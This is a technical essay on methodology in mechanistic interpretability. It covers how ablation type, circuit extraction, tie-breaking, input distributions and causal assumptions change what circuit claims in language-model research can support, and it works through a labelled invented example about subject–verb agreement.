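In a separate experiment from the one on *The Lion King*, Yavuz found that two interventions on the same neurons gave opposite results. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". From two layers, Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most. In this experiment, the margin is between the right letter and the wrong one.

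Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The neurons' individual effects were also almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Researchers might take these results as signs of a real mechanism. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely changed.

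This is because these neurons' activations barely change from question to question. Their typical activation had a magnitude of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from the neuron's average on the other questions. Zeroing a neuron therefore changed its activation about twenty times as much as replacing it with that average did. The model seems to rely on the neurons' average output as a constant, which zeroing removes but replacement leaves almost intact.

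The zeroing result supports "Setting these 12 neurons to zero weakens the right answer on questions of this kind." The swapping result supports "The differences in these neurons' values between capital questions have almost no effect on the answer." Neither supports "These neurons carry the information that Paris is the capital of France", although a reader would expect that kind of claim after a 27% drop and a clean random control. The strongest single neuron was also the same for all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the options, which is hard to reconcile with knowledge about a particular country.

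The neurons may still be relevant. For example, they could be part of a mechanism, shared by every prompt in the experiment, that helps the model answer with a letter. If so, swapping in values from ordinary prose might have a large effect. Yavuz recommends adding a content-matched control, in which the replacement values come from other inputs of the same kind, because comparing with random neurons can't show whether a group carries anything specific to the question.

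### Which circuit, and how to compare two

Claims about pairs of circuits, such as that two models solve a task in the same way, depend on further choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied such claims using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Their models had to predict the next step of a short proof. In an easy task, the model has proofs of p and q and must prove "p and q". In a compound task, it must prove "(p and q) or r" from the same material, which means choosing the left side of the "or" and then doing the easy task inside it.

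The nine tasks follow fixed logical rules, while the names and irrelevant premises vary at random. In ordinary language, a difference between two circuits could come from a quirk of the wording. This design let Sheng and Fu hold the task fixed and change only how they extracted and compared the circuits.

They extracted three kinds of circuit from each model:

- The core circuit is a compact set of components that still predicts the right step when they ablate the other candidates.
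- The extended support graph also includes the components that read, route and write the information around that core.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest of the circuits they tested whose prediction error stays within a chosen budget.

They then asked whether an ordinary model and a sparse one, with 75% of its weights held at zero, shared a circuit. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists with eight heads in common score 8/12, or 0.67. The average overlap was 0.666, which looks like good evidence for a shared mechanism.

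Almost all of the overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the software chose between them by their position in the model's list of heads. Both models list their heads in the same order, so the same heads tended to be chosen in both. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028.

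Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline that took the connection scores into account. An abstract about the same data could therefore have said either that "the two models share most of their important heads" or that "the two models' circuits overlap no more than chance." The second claim is much better supported, although failing to beat a baseline doesn't prove that the models share nothing.

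A paper also needs to report how its size threshold affects the results and how often the searches met it. Sheng and Fu varied the error budget of the pruning graph from 0.04 to 0.20, and the average share of nodes in the graph fell from 36% to 24%. The ranking of their training methods by circuit size changed between budgets of 0.04 and 0.08. At the strictest budget, only 30% of the searches found a circuit that met it, and the rest used the best candidate available. If a paper gave the budget but not this success rate, readers would wrongly assume that the other 70% of its circuits met the budget too.

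Sheng and Fu recommend that a study of extracted circuits state:

- which kind of graph it reports;
- the extraction rule and the pruning threshold;
- how it scores components and breaks ties;
- the random baseline for its comparisons;
- whether it treats a head's query and key, the two signals whose match determines where the head attends, as one node or two;
- the level of comparison that supports the claim, such as heads or groups of connections;
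- any boundary tests or negative controls that limit the interpretation.

The last item matters even in their own controlled setting. One group of models got 96% of proofs right on the usual format but under 1% when the irrelevant premises changed in an unfamiliar way. These models have no general ability to prove conjunctions, so a circuit from one of them can at most explain how it handles the usual format.

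The unit of analysis can reverse a finding. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, once from attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers that contain the neurons) and once from individual neurons. They formed a task circuit from the parts that appeared for at least half the prompts. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit when built from heads and blocks, but 3.9% when built from neurons. Depending on the unit, one could conclude that the model handles all examples of a task alike or that it handles nearly every example differently.

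The circuits made of larger units, heads and blocks, had the opposite weakness. They were far less specific to their tasks than the neuron circuits. With one of the two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Li and Subramani also found an overlap of 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task, and of 0.56 between one method's circuits for two different tasks. A statement about a task's circuit would therefore be hard to interpret if it didn't name the search method and the unit.

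### The inputs behind a task label

Researchers usually pay less attention to the input distribution D than to the ablation. They choose a task, write a few hundred prompts and report a circuit for the task, which assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this assumption by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then says what a given box contains.

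The tasks needed different circuits in Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below measure faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit ablated.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The search on the mixed prompts returned a single circuit that did at least as well as each specialized one. A researcher could not tell from its scores that it combined two mechanisms, but its connections suggest this, since 98% of them also appeared in one or both specialized circuits.

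Even within a single task, a circuit found on some prompts can fail on others. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, testing each variant's circuit on the other variant. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one model, the circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

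These failures are stronger evidence of different mechanisms than low overlap would be. Circuits for two parallel routes to the same answer might barely overlap, but each would still work on the other's prompts. A circuit that stops working must lack something that the new prompts require. The one-way failures are more ambiguous, since the circuit that transferred may contain the other mechanism as well as its own.

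The scope of a circuit claim therefore has to be investigated rather than assumed from a task label. "This circuit performs entity binding" might have to be narrowed to "this circuit retrieves the first few objects in a list of eight". Rai and colleagues propose that, before searching for circuits, researchers group prompts that the model handles alike. They grouped prompts by which connections seemed to contribute to the answer. This separated different tasks well, and it mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups. For now, testing a circuit on deliberately varied prompts seems a more dependable way to find its limits.

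### From artificial interventions to normal operation

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that it makes claims precise but uninteresting. People want to know how a model works when nobody is interfering with it, and they may learn little about that from an exact statement of what happens when 118 heads are set to their average values.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) supports this objection. It found that common interventions often push a network's internal values outside their natural range. In constructed examples, this activated hidden pathways that produced the expected behaviour, so the experiment appeared to confirm a mechanism the network didn't normally use. Such a shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect later parts of the network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that measuring how far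 the values have moved can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, and that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, argue that ablation can make a worse circuit look better. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the signals that reach the parts inside it, and this affects some circuits less than others. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, counting as better the one that more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts. On four language tasks, the worse circuit got the better score on a standard faithfulness measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method that produced the circuits.

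Those figures come from resample ablation, where the wrong choice usually lowered agreement only slightly, by about one to two percentage points on average. Zero ablation led to much larger losses. In one set of circuits for comparing years, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. However, Geng and colleagues always judged which circuit was better under resample ablation, so their standard was itself an artificial intervention. The result therefore shows that zero and resample ablation often rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is closer to how the model normally works.

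Their other experiment bears more directly on normal operation. They took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the undisturbed model's signals. In 96 pairs, restoring a particular set of signals reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, so a typical set need not have worked, but in 60 pairs restoring roughly 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. Some faithfulness scores evidently depend on a few disturbed inputs that have little to do with the circuit's own quality.

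The best reply to the sceptic is to test several interventions that disturb the model in different ways and to claim only what holds across them. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small family of intervention distributions, such as one weak and one strong. If θ₁, …, θₖ are the scores under k distributions, the claim "this circuit keeps at least 80% of the performance under all of them" means that the smallest θ is at least 0.8. A circuit whose score depended on one peculiar disturbance would probably fail this test, but the test would not detect a hidden pathway that every intervention activates.

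Applying this rule mechanically would discard useful results. Yavuz's 12 neurons have a large effect under one intervention and almost none under another, so no effect holds across both. But that difference revealed that the neurons act as a constant. When interventions give different results for a reason the researcher can explain, it is better to report two narrow claims than nothing.

### What several interventions cost

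Part of the cost is computing time. A standard bound that Asiaee uses gives the number of tests needed to estimate θ to within ε with probability 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the simple method needs 738 tests per intervention distribution, or 3,690 for five. Asiaee's sharper method needs fewer when scores vary little. It took 102 tests to establish that one indirect-object circuit restored at least 90% of the behaviour, while a version of the simple method took 1,875. Claiming that a circuit passes on all five distributions requires no correction for multiple testing, because a circuit that fails on one would still have to pass there by chance. Reporting only the best of the five results does require a correction.

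Extra searches take far more computing than extra metrics, which can come from the same runs, as the three computed by Geng and colleagues did. Re-scoring a finished circuit under a new ablation shows whether that circuit holds up, but showing that the search would have found the same circuit requires running the search again. Geng and colleagues ran 1,680 searches, mostly on small models, with a limit of 30 minutes each, or up to 840 hours of computing in total.

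The other drawback is that the claims get weaker. The smallest of several scores can fall but never rise as a researcher adds interventions, and one harsh intervention can give a low score to a circuit that does well on the rest. The researcher then has to decide whether that intervention exposed a real fault or merely broke the model, and more runs won't settle that. Asiaee states that the method makes the estimate of θ reliable but leaves open whether θ captures the causal structure of interest.

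## Stating the causal question and its assumptions

Even with a precise circuit score, a researcher still needs to state which causal question the score answers and what must be true for that answer to support a claim about the mechanism. Two position papers from 2026 propose ways to do this. Joshi and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask authors to name the estimand, the class of interventions and the equivalence class. Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask them to list the assumptions that connect their evidence to their causal claim. Both papers surveyed published work and found that authors seldom do either.

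### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues define the intervention class as the set of manipulations needed to measure the estimand. The equivalence class contains all the hypotheses that the researcher cannot tell apart through their interactions with the model. They illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Someone who can only look at the filings and weigh them has to treat them as the same, but could separate them with a magnet. Similarly, {A} and {B} in the OR network are equivalent for a researcher who only tests whether a circuit preserves the behaviour.

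Joshi and colleagues use the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to help authors choose an estimand. The ladder sorts causal questions into three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

| Rung | Question about refusal | Claim the evidence supports | Claim it does not support |
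|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | One can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will extend to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

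Let h be the activations, h̃ the values that replace them, and y the output. The association question is how p(y | h) differs from p(y), and the intervention question is how p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y). The counterfactual question is what output, y_{h←h̃}(x₀), the model would have given on a single prompt x₀ if h had been h̃.

A layer's activations can predict refusal very well without contributing to it. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent words and trigger the refusal by another route, while also leaving a trace in the layer under study. Overwriting that trace would then have no effect on the refusal.

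Joshi and colleagues also use this vocabulary to diagnose two common mistakes, one of which is treating a sufficient component as a necessary one. Patching can show that a set of components S is a control handle, but calling S "the mechanism" also suggests that the output would have been different without S. They write this claim as y_{h_S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀) and place it on the counterfactual rung.

The other mistake is going from "a circuit" to "the circuit", which treats evidence that a circuit exists (∃S) as evidence that it is unique up to a stated equivalence (∃!S). Stronger evidence of the same effect doesn't show that the circuit is unique, because other circuits would produce the effect too. Researchers have to rule those out, or add constraints on what counts as an explanation until only one remains.

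### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu sum up their argument as "validation is not identification". A validation metric, such as faithfulness, measures what changed when researchers intervened. An identification assumption is part of the justification for attributing that change to one mechanism rather than another. They argue that papers often report the metric as if it also provided that justification.

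They list three assumptions behind activation patching:

- **Circuit completeness:** the targeted components account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the behavioural metric reflects the causal property of interest.

Metric sufficiency is the easiest assumption to overlook. In the Mary-and-John task, the score for "Mary" could stay well above the score for "John" while both fell below the score for "the". A researcher relying on the difference between the two names would then conclude that the behaviour had survived, even though the model no longer answered with a name.

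Other methods need other assumptions. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into a large set of features, and researchers who explain behaviour with these features usually assume they are the model's own basic units. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This result is hard to reconcile with there being a single correct set of features.

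Lin and Liu model their proposal on econometrics, the statistical study of economic data. Suppose that people who took a training course later earn more than people who didn't. The course may have raised their wages, or ambitious people may have been more likely to sign up. To claim an effect, economists typically assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, signing up is unrelated to what each person would have earned with or without the course. They also assume that one person's training doesn't affect another's wages, which would be false if trainees took jobs that others would have got. Stating these assumptions has not ended the disputes in economics, as Lin and Liu acknowledge, but it gives critics specific assumptions to challenge.

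The analogy is looser than they suggest. The economist needs assumptions to measure the effect at all, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the course. An interpretability researcher can set the activations directly and run the model both ways, so "Ablating these heads lowers the score by 60%" is true even if the circuit is incomplete and the ablation activates backups. The researcher needs assumptions to claim further that the heads play a particular role in a normal run, or that they are the whole mechanism. The more a paper claims, the more assumptions it needs to list.

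Lin and Liu set out five requirements for authors:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims causation or only association.
2. If it claims causation, name the identification strategy that supports the claim.
3. Include a numbered section of identification assumptions, giving the content of each, why it is plausible and what evidence there is for it.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could show it to be false, an analysis of how the conclusions change if it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
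5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu apply this protocol to Wang and colleagues' study. The revised abstract would state a causal claim supported by activation patching, assuming completeness and exclusivity. But Wang and colleagues had already tested completeness, and their greedy search had found large gaps between the circuit and the model. An honest assumptions section would have had to report that completeness failed, and the paper would have had to narrow its claim accordingly. This seems a better argument for the protocol than Lin and Liu's, which is that the paper left its assumptions unstated.

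### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

The evidence behind the exclusivity assumption comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which studies subspace patching. This method replaces only part of a component's value. That value is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Subspace patching moves the point along one chosen direction until it matches the value from the other run in that direction, and leaves the rest of the value unchanged.

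The toy network has three hidden units. An input x sets their values (h₁, h₂, h₃) to (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected, since its output weight is 0. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since its value is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run on 5. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Suppose the researcher instead patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4/√2 in this direction, so the patch adds (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

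The network now behaves exactly as if its input were 5, although h₃ still holds 1. Variation in the disconnected unit made the patch large, and the patch gave the dormant unit a value that no input produces. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores its input along v.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They looked for the signal about which name comes first using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have a desired effect when patched. They searched in one layer of neurons, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

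| What they patched | Layer of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire value | −8% | 123.6% |

In the layer of neurons, most of the effect depended on a disconnected part of the direction, which cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is very weak evidence about what the layer has learned. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference, and they consider that direction faithful to the model's computation.

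Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They note that the direction in the layer of neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also argue that h₃ itself would fail the test because, by their calculation, removing the part of h₃'s direction that does not affect the output leaves only 20% of the effect, so the toy network outputs 1.8 instead of 5.

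That calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a vector of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. But v then passes the test as well, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction, and both h₃ and v reduce to that direction once the part that doesn't affect the output is removed. So the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in the toy network, though it clearly separates the two learned directions in GPT-2.

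The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a pathway. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's coordinates would make v the carrier of the signal. They also concede that the layer in GPT-2 could contain two real pathways that normally cancel out, and that patching along one direction would separate them. They think this is unlikely because strong effects should rarely cancel almost exactly. Whether the assumption that patching activates no dormant pathway holds therefore depends partly on which parts of the network one treats as units.

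A researcher can still check for the most suspicious cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing a learned direction with a patch of the entire state at the same place, which involves no training and so shows what the network itself produces there. They recommend three steps:

1. Measure the effect of patching the entire state, with its uncertainty.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and don't count any excess as stronger evidence about that place.
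3. If the learned direction has an effect and the entire state has none, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

This check flags the layer of neurons (46.7% versus −8%). But it measures only effect size, so it can't confirm that a direction is the right one. In the toy network, patching v and patching all three units both give 5, so the check detects no problem. In the residual stream, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues trust also has a larger effect than patching the entire state.

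Lin and Liu criticize Wang and colleagues for not addressing the problem of parallel pathways. This is unfair, because Makelov and colleagues published their result a year later. Their result also concerns directions inside a component, whereas Wang and colleagues intervened on whole heads. With whole heads, the main worry is that ablation activates backup heads, which Wang and colleagues reported.

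### What rerunning the network settles

Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual rung and describe counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This difficulty is familiar in medicine, where a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But a researcher can run a network on a prompt, ablate S, and run it on the same prompt again.

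Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: inferring the background conditions from what happened (abduction), making the change (action), and working out the result with the background conditions held fixed (prediction). Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the action step, because abduction and prediction require a structural model, which describes how each variable depends on the others.

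For a deterministic network, that account is the network itself. The prompt and the weights fix every internal value, so there is nothing left to infer by abduction, and running the network again with the intervention gives the prediction. Suppose the correct name leads by 3.2 on some prompt in the normal run and trails by 0.5 when S is set to zero. Then we can be as certain as the field allows that setting S to zero would have changed the answer on that prompt.

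Language models often choose each word at random according to its probability, so two runs can differ by chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats the output as a fixed function of the model's scores and random noise, so using the same noise in both runs removes differences due to chance. If nobody recorded the noise, the method infers noise consistent with the observed text. Different noise could have produced the same text, so the answer is a range of possible texts with probabilities.

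Rerunning the model also gives the effect on each prompt, which is more informative than the usual average. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that a counterfactual is the outcome of an intervention for one case, and that averaging over cases gives the population-level result. If ablating S lowers the score by 1 on average, it might lower it by 1 on every prompt, or lower it by 4 on half of them and raise it by 2 on the rest. The researcher has already computed the individual effects to get the average, so reporting them requires no further runs.

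However, the rerun shows only the effect of that ablation on that input. The researcher still has to decide what "without S" should mean. Setting S to zero and setting it to its average are different counterfactuals, and each has its own exact answer. Yavuz's 12 neurons mattered a lot under zeroing and hardly at all under swapping, and more reruns wouldn't show which result tells us whether the neurons are "really" necessary.

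Asking whether a head causes an answer leaves open which other components to hold fixed. If the head has a backup, ablating the head may leave the answer intact when the backup is free to respond, but remove it when the researcher holds the backup at its normal value. Both results are accurate, so the choice depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher who wants to disable the behaviour should let the backup respond, as it will in practice, while one who wants to know what produced the answer in the original run should hold the backup fixed.

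The rerun also doesn't show whether other circuits can produce the behaviour. If the behaviour fails without S, the rest of the network could not produce it under that ablation. But another circuit that shares some components with S could still be sufficient, as {A, D} was alongside {A, B} in the earlier example.

Joshi and colleagues' pessimism is better justified for counterfactuals about concepts. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" describes an ablation only once someone has established which activations encode that recognition. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when activation patching coincides with a true counterfactual. It does for one stated ablation on one input to a deterministic network, and a paper can report necessity in that sense.

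### Rewriting an invented finding

In this invented example, a team studies how a language model with 384 attention heads chooses "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The team finds 14 heads that seem responsible and writes, "These heads are the circuit for subject–verb agreement."

The team tested the model on 400 short sentences, and it got 392 right. The right verb led the wrong one by 4.0 on average. This lead fell to 3.4 when the team set every head except the 14 to its average value. When the team instead set only the 14 heads to their average values, the lead fell to −0.8, and the answer changed on 310 of the 392 sentences the model had got right. When the team also held the other heads at their normal values, the answer changed on 351.

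The seven items below are from Joshi and colleagues' checklist, with the team's answers.

| Checklist item | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The lead of the right verb, averaged over the sentences, with the other heads or with the 14 heads set to their averages |
| Rung of the evidence | Intervention for the averages, and counterfactual for the effect of this ablation on each tested sentence |
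| Rung of the claim | The same, once the team drops "the circuit" |
| Does the evidence reach the claim's rung? | Yes |
| Alternatives not ruled out | Other circuits. A second search found 15 heads, 9 of them shared with the first circuit, that keep 82% of the lead |
| Robustness | With resample ablation, the 14 heads keep 75% of the lead, compared with 85% under mean ablation |
| Scope | Short English sentences in this model. With a long clause between subject and verb, the heads keep only 41% |

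Lin and Liu would also require the assumptions, with evidence for each.

| Assumption | Reason to expect it | Test and result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The 14 heads keep 85% of the lead on their own | Ablating the same heads in circuit and model gave leads that differed by up to 1.7 | It fails, so the team cannot call the circuit complete |
| Exclusivity | Average values are less disruptive than zeros | Holding the other heads fixed raised the number of changed answers from 310 to 351 | It probably fails on some sentences, so 310 may understate the heads' normal role |
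| Metric sufficiency | The sentences leave little room for other verbs | After the ablation, "is" or "are" was still the top choice on 381 of the 400 sentences | It mostly holds. Otherwise the ablation might have damaged grammar in general |

The abstract could then read: "We make a causal claim based on ablating attention heads. On short English sentences, 14 of this model's 384 heads keep 85% of the right verb's lead when we set the other heads to their averages. Setting the 14 to their averages changes the answer on 310 of the 392 sentences that the model got right. Other heads appear to compensate on some sentences, and a different circuit of 15 heads keeps 82% of the lead, so we do not claim that the 14-head circuit is complete or unique."

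This is longer than the original sentence, but unlike the original, it lets a reader predict the result of repeating the experiment. The second search had also already contradicted the original. A team that hadn't run a second search could write "we did not search for other circuits".

Authors should fill in the checklist by writing out the quantity they measured, because its examples are unreliable. The checklist lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, but the paper's coding rules treat "encodes" as a sign of a counterfactual claim. It also lists activation patching as intervention and interchange interventions as counterfactual, although many researchers use the two names for the same operation. According to an appendix to the paper, interchange interventions do not reach the counterfactual rung.

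### Objections to formal disclosure

Lin and Liu consider three objections. Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering, in which case a method has to work and its causal pedigree doesn't matter. Lin and Liu reply that their protocol applies only to papers that use causal language, and that others can describe their results without it. This concedes too much. An engineer who reports that removing some heads stops a behaviour has made a causal claim, whatever verbs the report uses, and other engineers will rely on it. What the engineer can reasonably skip is the defence of completeness or uniqueness, because the claim doesn't depend on either. The intervention and the range of inputs still need stating. (A more ambitious version of the objection would judge explanations entirely by their usefulness.)

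Another objection is that formal disclosure is premature in such a young field. Lin and Liu answer that they impose no causal framework and ask authors only to state what their interventions already assume. I find this convincing for stating assumptions but less so for testing them. Nobody can check completeness exhaustively in a circuit of 26 heads, and researchers don't yet agree on what would violate exclusivity, as the dispute over subspace patching shows. The protocol allows for this by letting authors state what finding would count against an assumption instead of testing it. For exclusivity, they would do best to name a concrete result, such as a learned direction that has an effect when patched even though patching the entire state has none.

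The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure sections would turn into boilerplate. Lin and Liu want guidance that helps reviewers tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, and they supply templates for authors to copy. Templates make an honest section easier to write, but they help just as much with an empty one. "We assume that patching does not activate parallel circuits" could go into any paper, whereas the line about 310 and 351 changed answers can't be reused because it reports an experiment on those particular heads. Reviewers could therefore insist that authors report a measured result for at least one assumption, and that they change the abstract if the result counts against it.

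## Reporting a class of explanations instead of one

The team in the invented example found two circuits for one behaviour and could only say that neither was unique. It could say more by identifying and reporting what the circuits have in common. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating a finding "up to" an equivalence class, a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

Mathematicians use "up to" in the same way when they say that the integral of 2x is x² up to a constant. In the earlier model y = (a + b)x + noise, all the pairs (a, b) with the same sum form one class. Joshi and colleagues define a quantity as identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every member of a class and a different value for each class. A researcher who measures it can tell which class is right, but not which member of that class.

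Reporting a class of explanations only works if the classes don't overlap, and grouping explanations that are "close enough" doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a team counts two circuits as equivalent when their faithfulness scores differ by at most 3 points. Circuits scoring 84% and 87% are then equivalent, as are circuits scoring 87% and 90%, but circuits scoring 84% and 90% are not. The team can avoid the problem by comparing every circuit with one fixed standard, such as keeping at least 85% of the full model's score.

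### How alike the explanations have to be

"Equivalent" can mean at least four things.

| What is the same | Example | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the stated prompts | {A} and {B} in the OR network each give the right answer alone | The effect of ablating A |
| Behaviour under the tested interventions | Two algorithms that both line up with one XOR network when researchers swap values | The steps inside the network |
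| Algorithm | Two sets of heads that both find the repeated name and copy the other one | Where in the network the steps happen |
| Usefulness for a purpose | Two circuits that predict the same errors | Anything the purpose doesn't depend on |

These criteria for equivalence do not form a scale from loose to strict. Two circuits that run the same algorithm in different heads are equivalent for someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes, but not for someone who wants to remove the behaviour and may have to ablate both.

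Joshi and colleagues give a table of three tasks and the weakest equivalence that each seems to need. The table covers representations rather than circuits. A representation here means the coordinates in which a researcher describes a model's activations.

| Task | Equivalence needed | What may vary within the class |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine | Any invertible linear mixing of the coordinates, plus a shift |
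| Steering the model | Blockwise | Mixing among the coordinates of one concept, but not between concepts |
| Editing a piece of knowledge | Elementwise | Only the order and scale of the coordinates |

Classification has the weakest requirement because a linear classifier can undo the mixing. Suppose a classifier uses w·h + c on the activations h, and another researcher describes the same activations as h′ = Mh + b. The weights w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w and the constant c − w′·b give the same decisions on h′. But changing one coordinate of h′ can change many coordinates of h, so an edit meant to change a single fact could change others too. Joshi and colleagues list the weakest equivalence that suffices in practice as an open question, so the table is a proposal and not an experimental result.

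### Same algorithm, defined by implementations

"Same algorithm" is the hardest of the four meanings to define. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines it indirectly, through implementations. An implementation of an interpretation is any network that the interpretation accurately describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. The two methods of computing XOR are not equivalent under this definition, because a network could contain a signal for "both inputs are on" and so implement only one of them.

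In practice the match will only be approximate. If S₁ and S₂ are the two sets of implementations and d is a distance between networks, Sun and Toneva require that

max( sup over F in S₁ of d(F, S₂), sup over G in S₂ of d(G, S₁) ) < ε,

where d(F, S₂) is the distance from F to the nearest member of S₂. In words, no implementation of either interpretation is far from an implementation of the other.

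Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the interpretations include. At one extreme, an interpretation treats the whole network as a single box that turns prompts into answers. Every network that gives the right answers implements it, so having the same output is enough to count as using the same algorithm. At the other extreme, the interpretation specifies every value in the circuit, and only an identical circuit implements it. A claim that two networks use the same algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it states the level of detail.

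Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They alter components outside a model's circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged, and treat the result as another implementation. To compare two models, they check whether one model's internal representations are closer to those of its own altered version or to those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, the altered version should be closer about half the time, which gives a "congruity" of 1. If the altered version is always closer, congruity is 0.

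They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four hand-built algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries, with 100 implementations of each. Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the Mary-and-John task, it averaged at least 0.73 within each of two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies of those models.

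One weakness is that the sampling starts from a known circuit. If a model contains several circuits for a task, the researcher may alter parts of one on the assumption that they are irrelevant to another. The altered models also stay close to the original, so they cover only a small part of the set the definition refers to.

### Two circuits that share 4.1% of their connections

A class of explanations is worth reporting when its members are variants of one mechanism, because the class then describes that mechanism better than any one member does. When the members are separate mechanisms, calling them equivalent hides an important fact about the model.

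Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue for separate mechanisms. They look for circuits that can do a task even when everything outside them is set to zero. Once they have found a circuit R, they search again with a penalty for reusing its connections:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the connections e in R.

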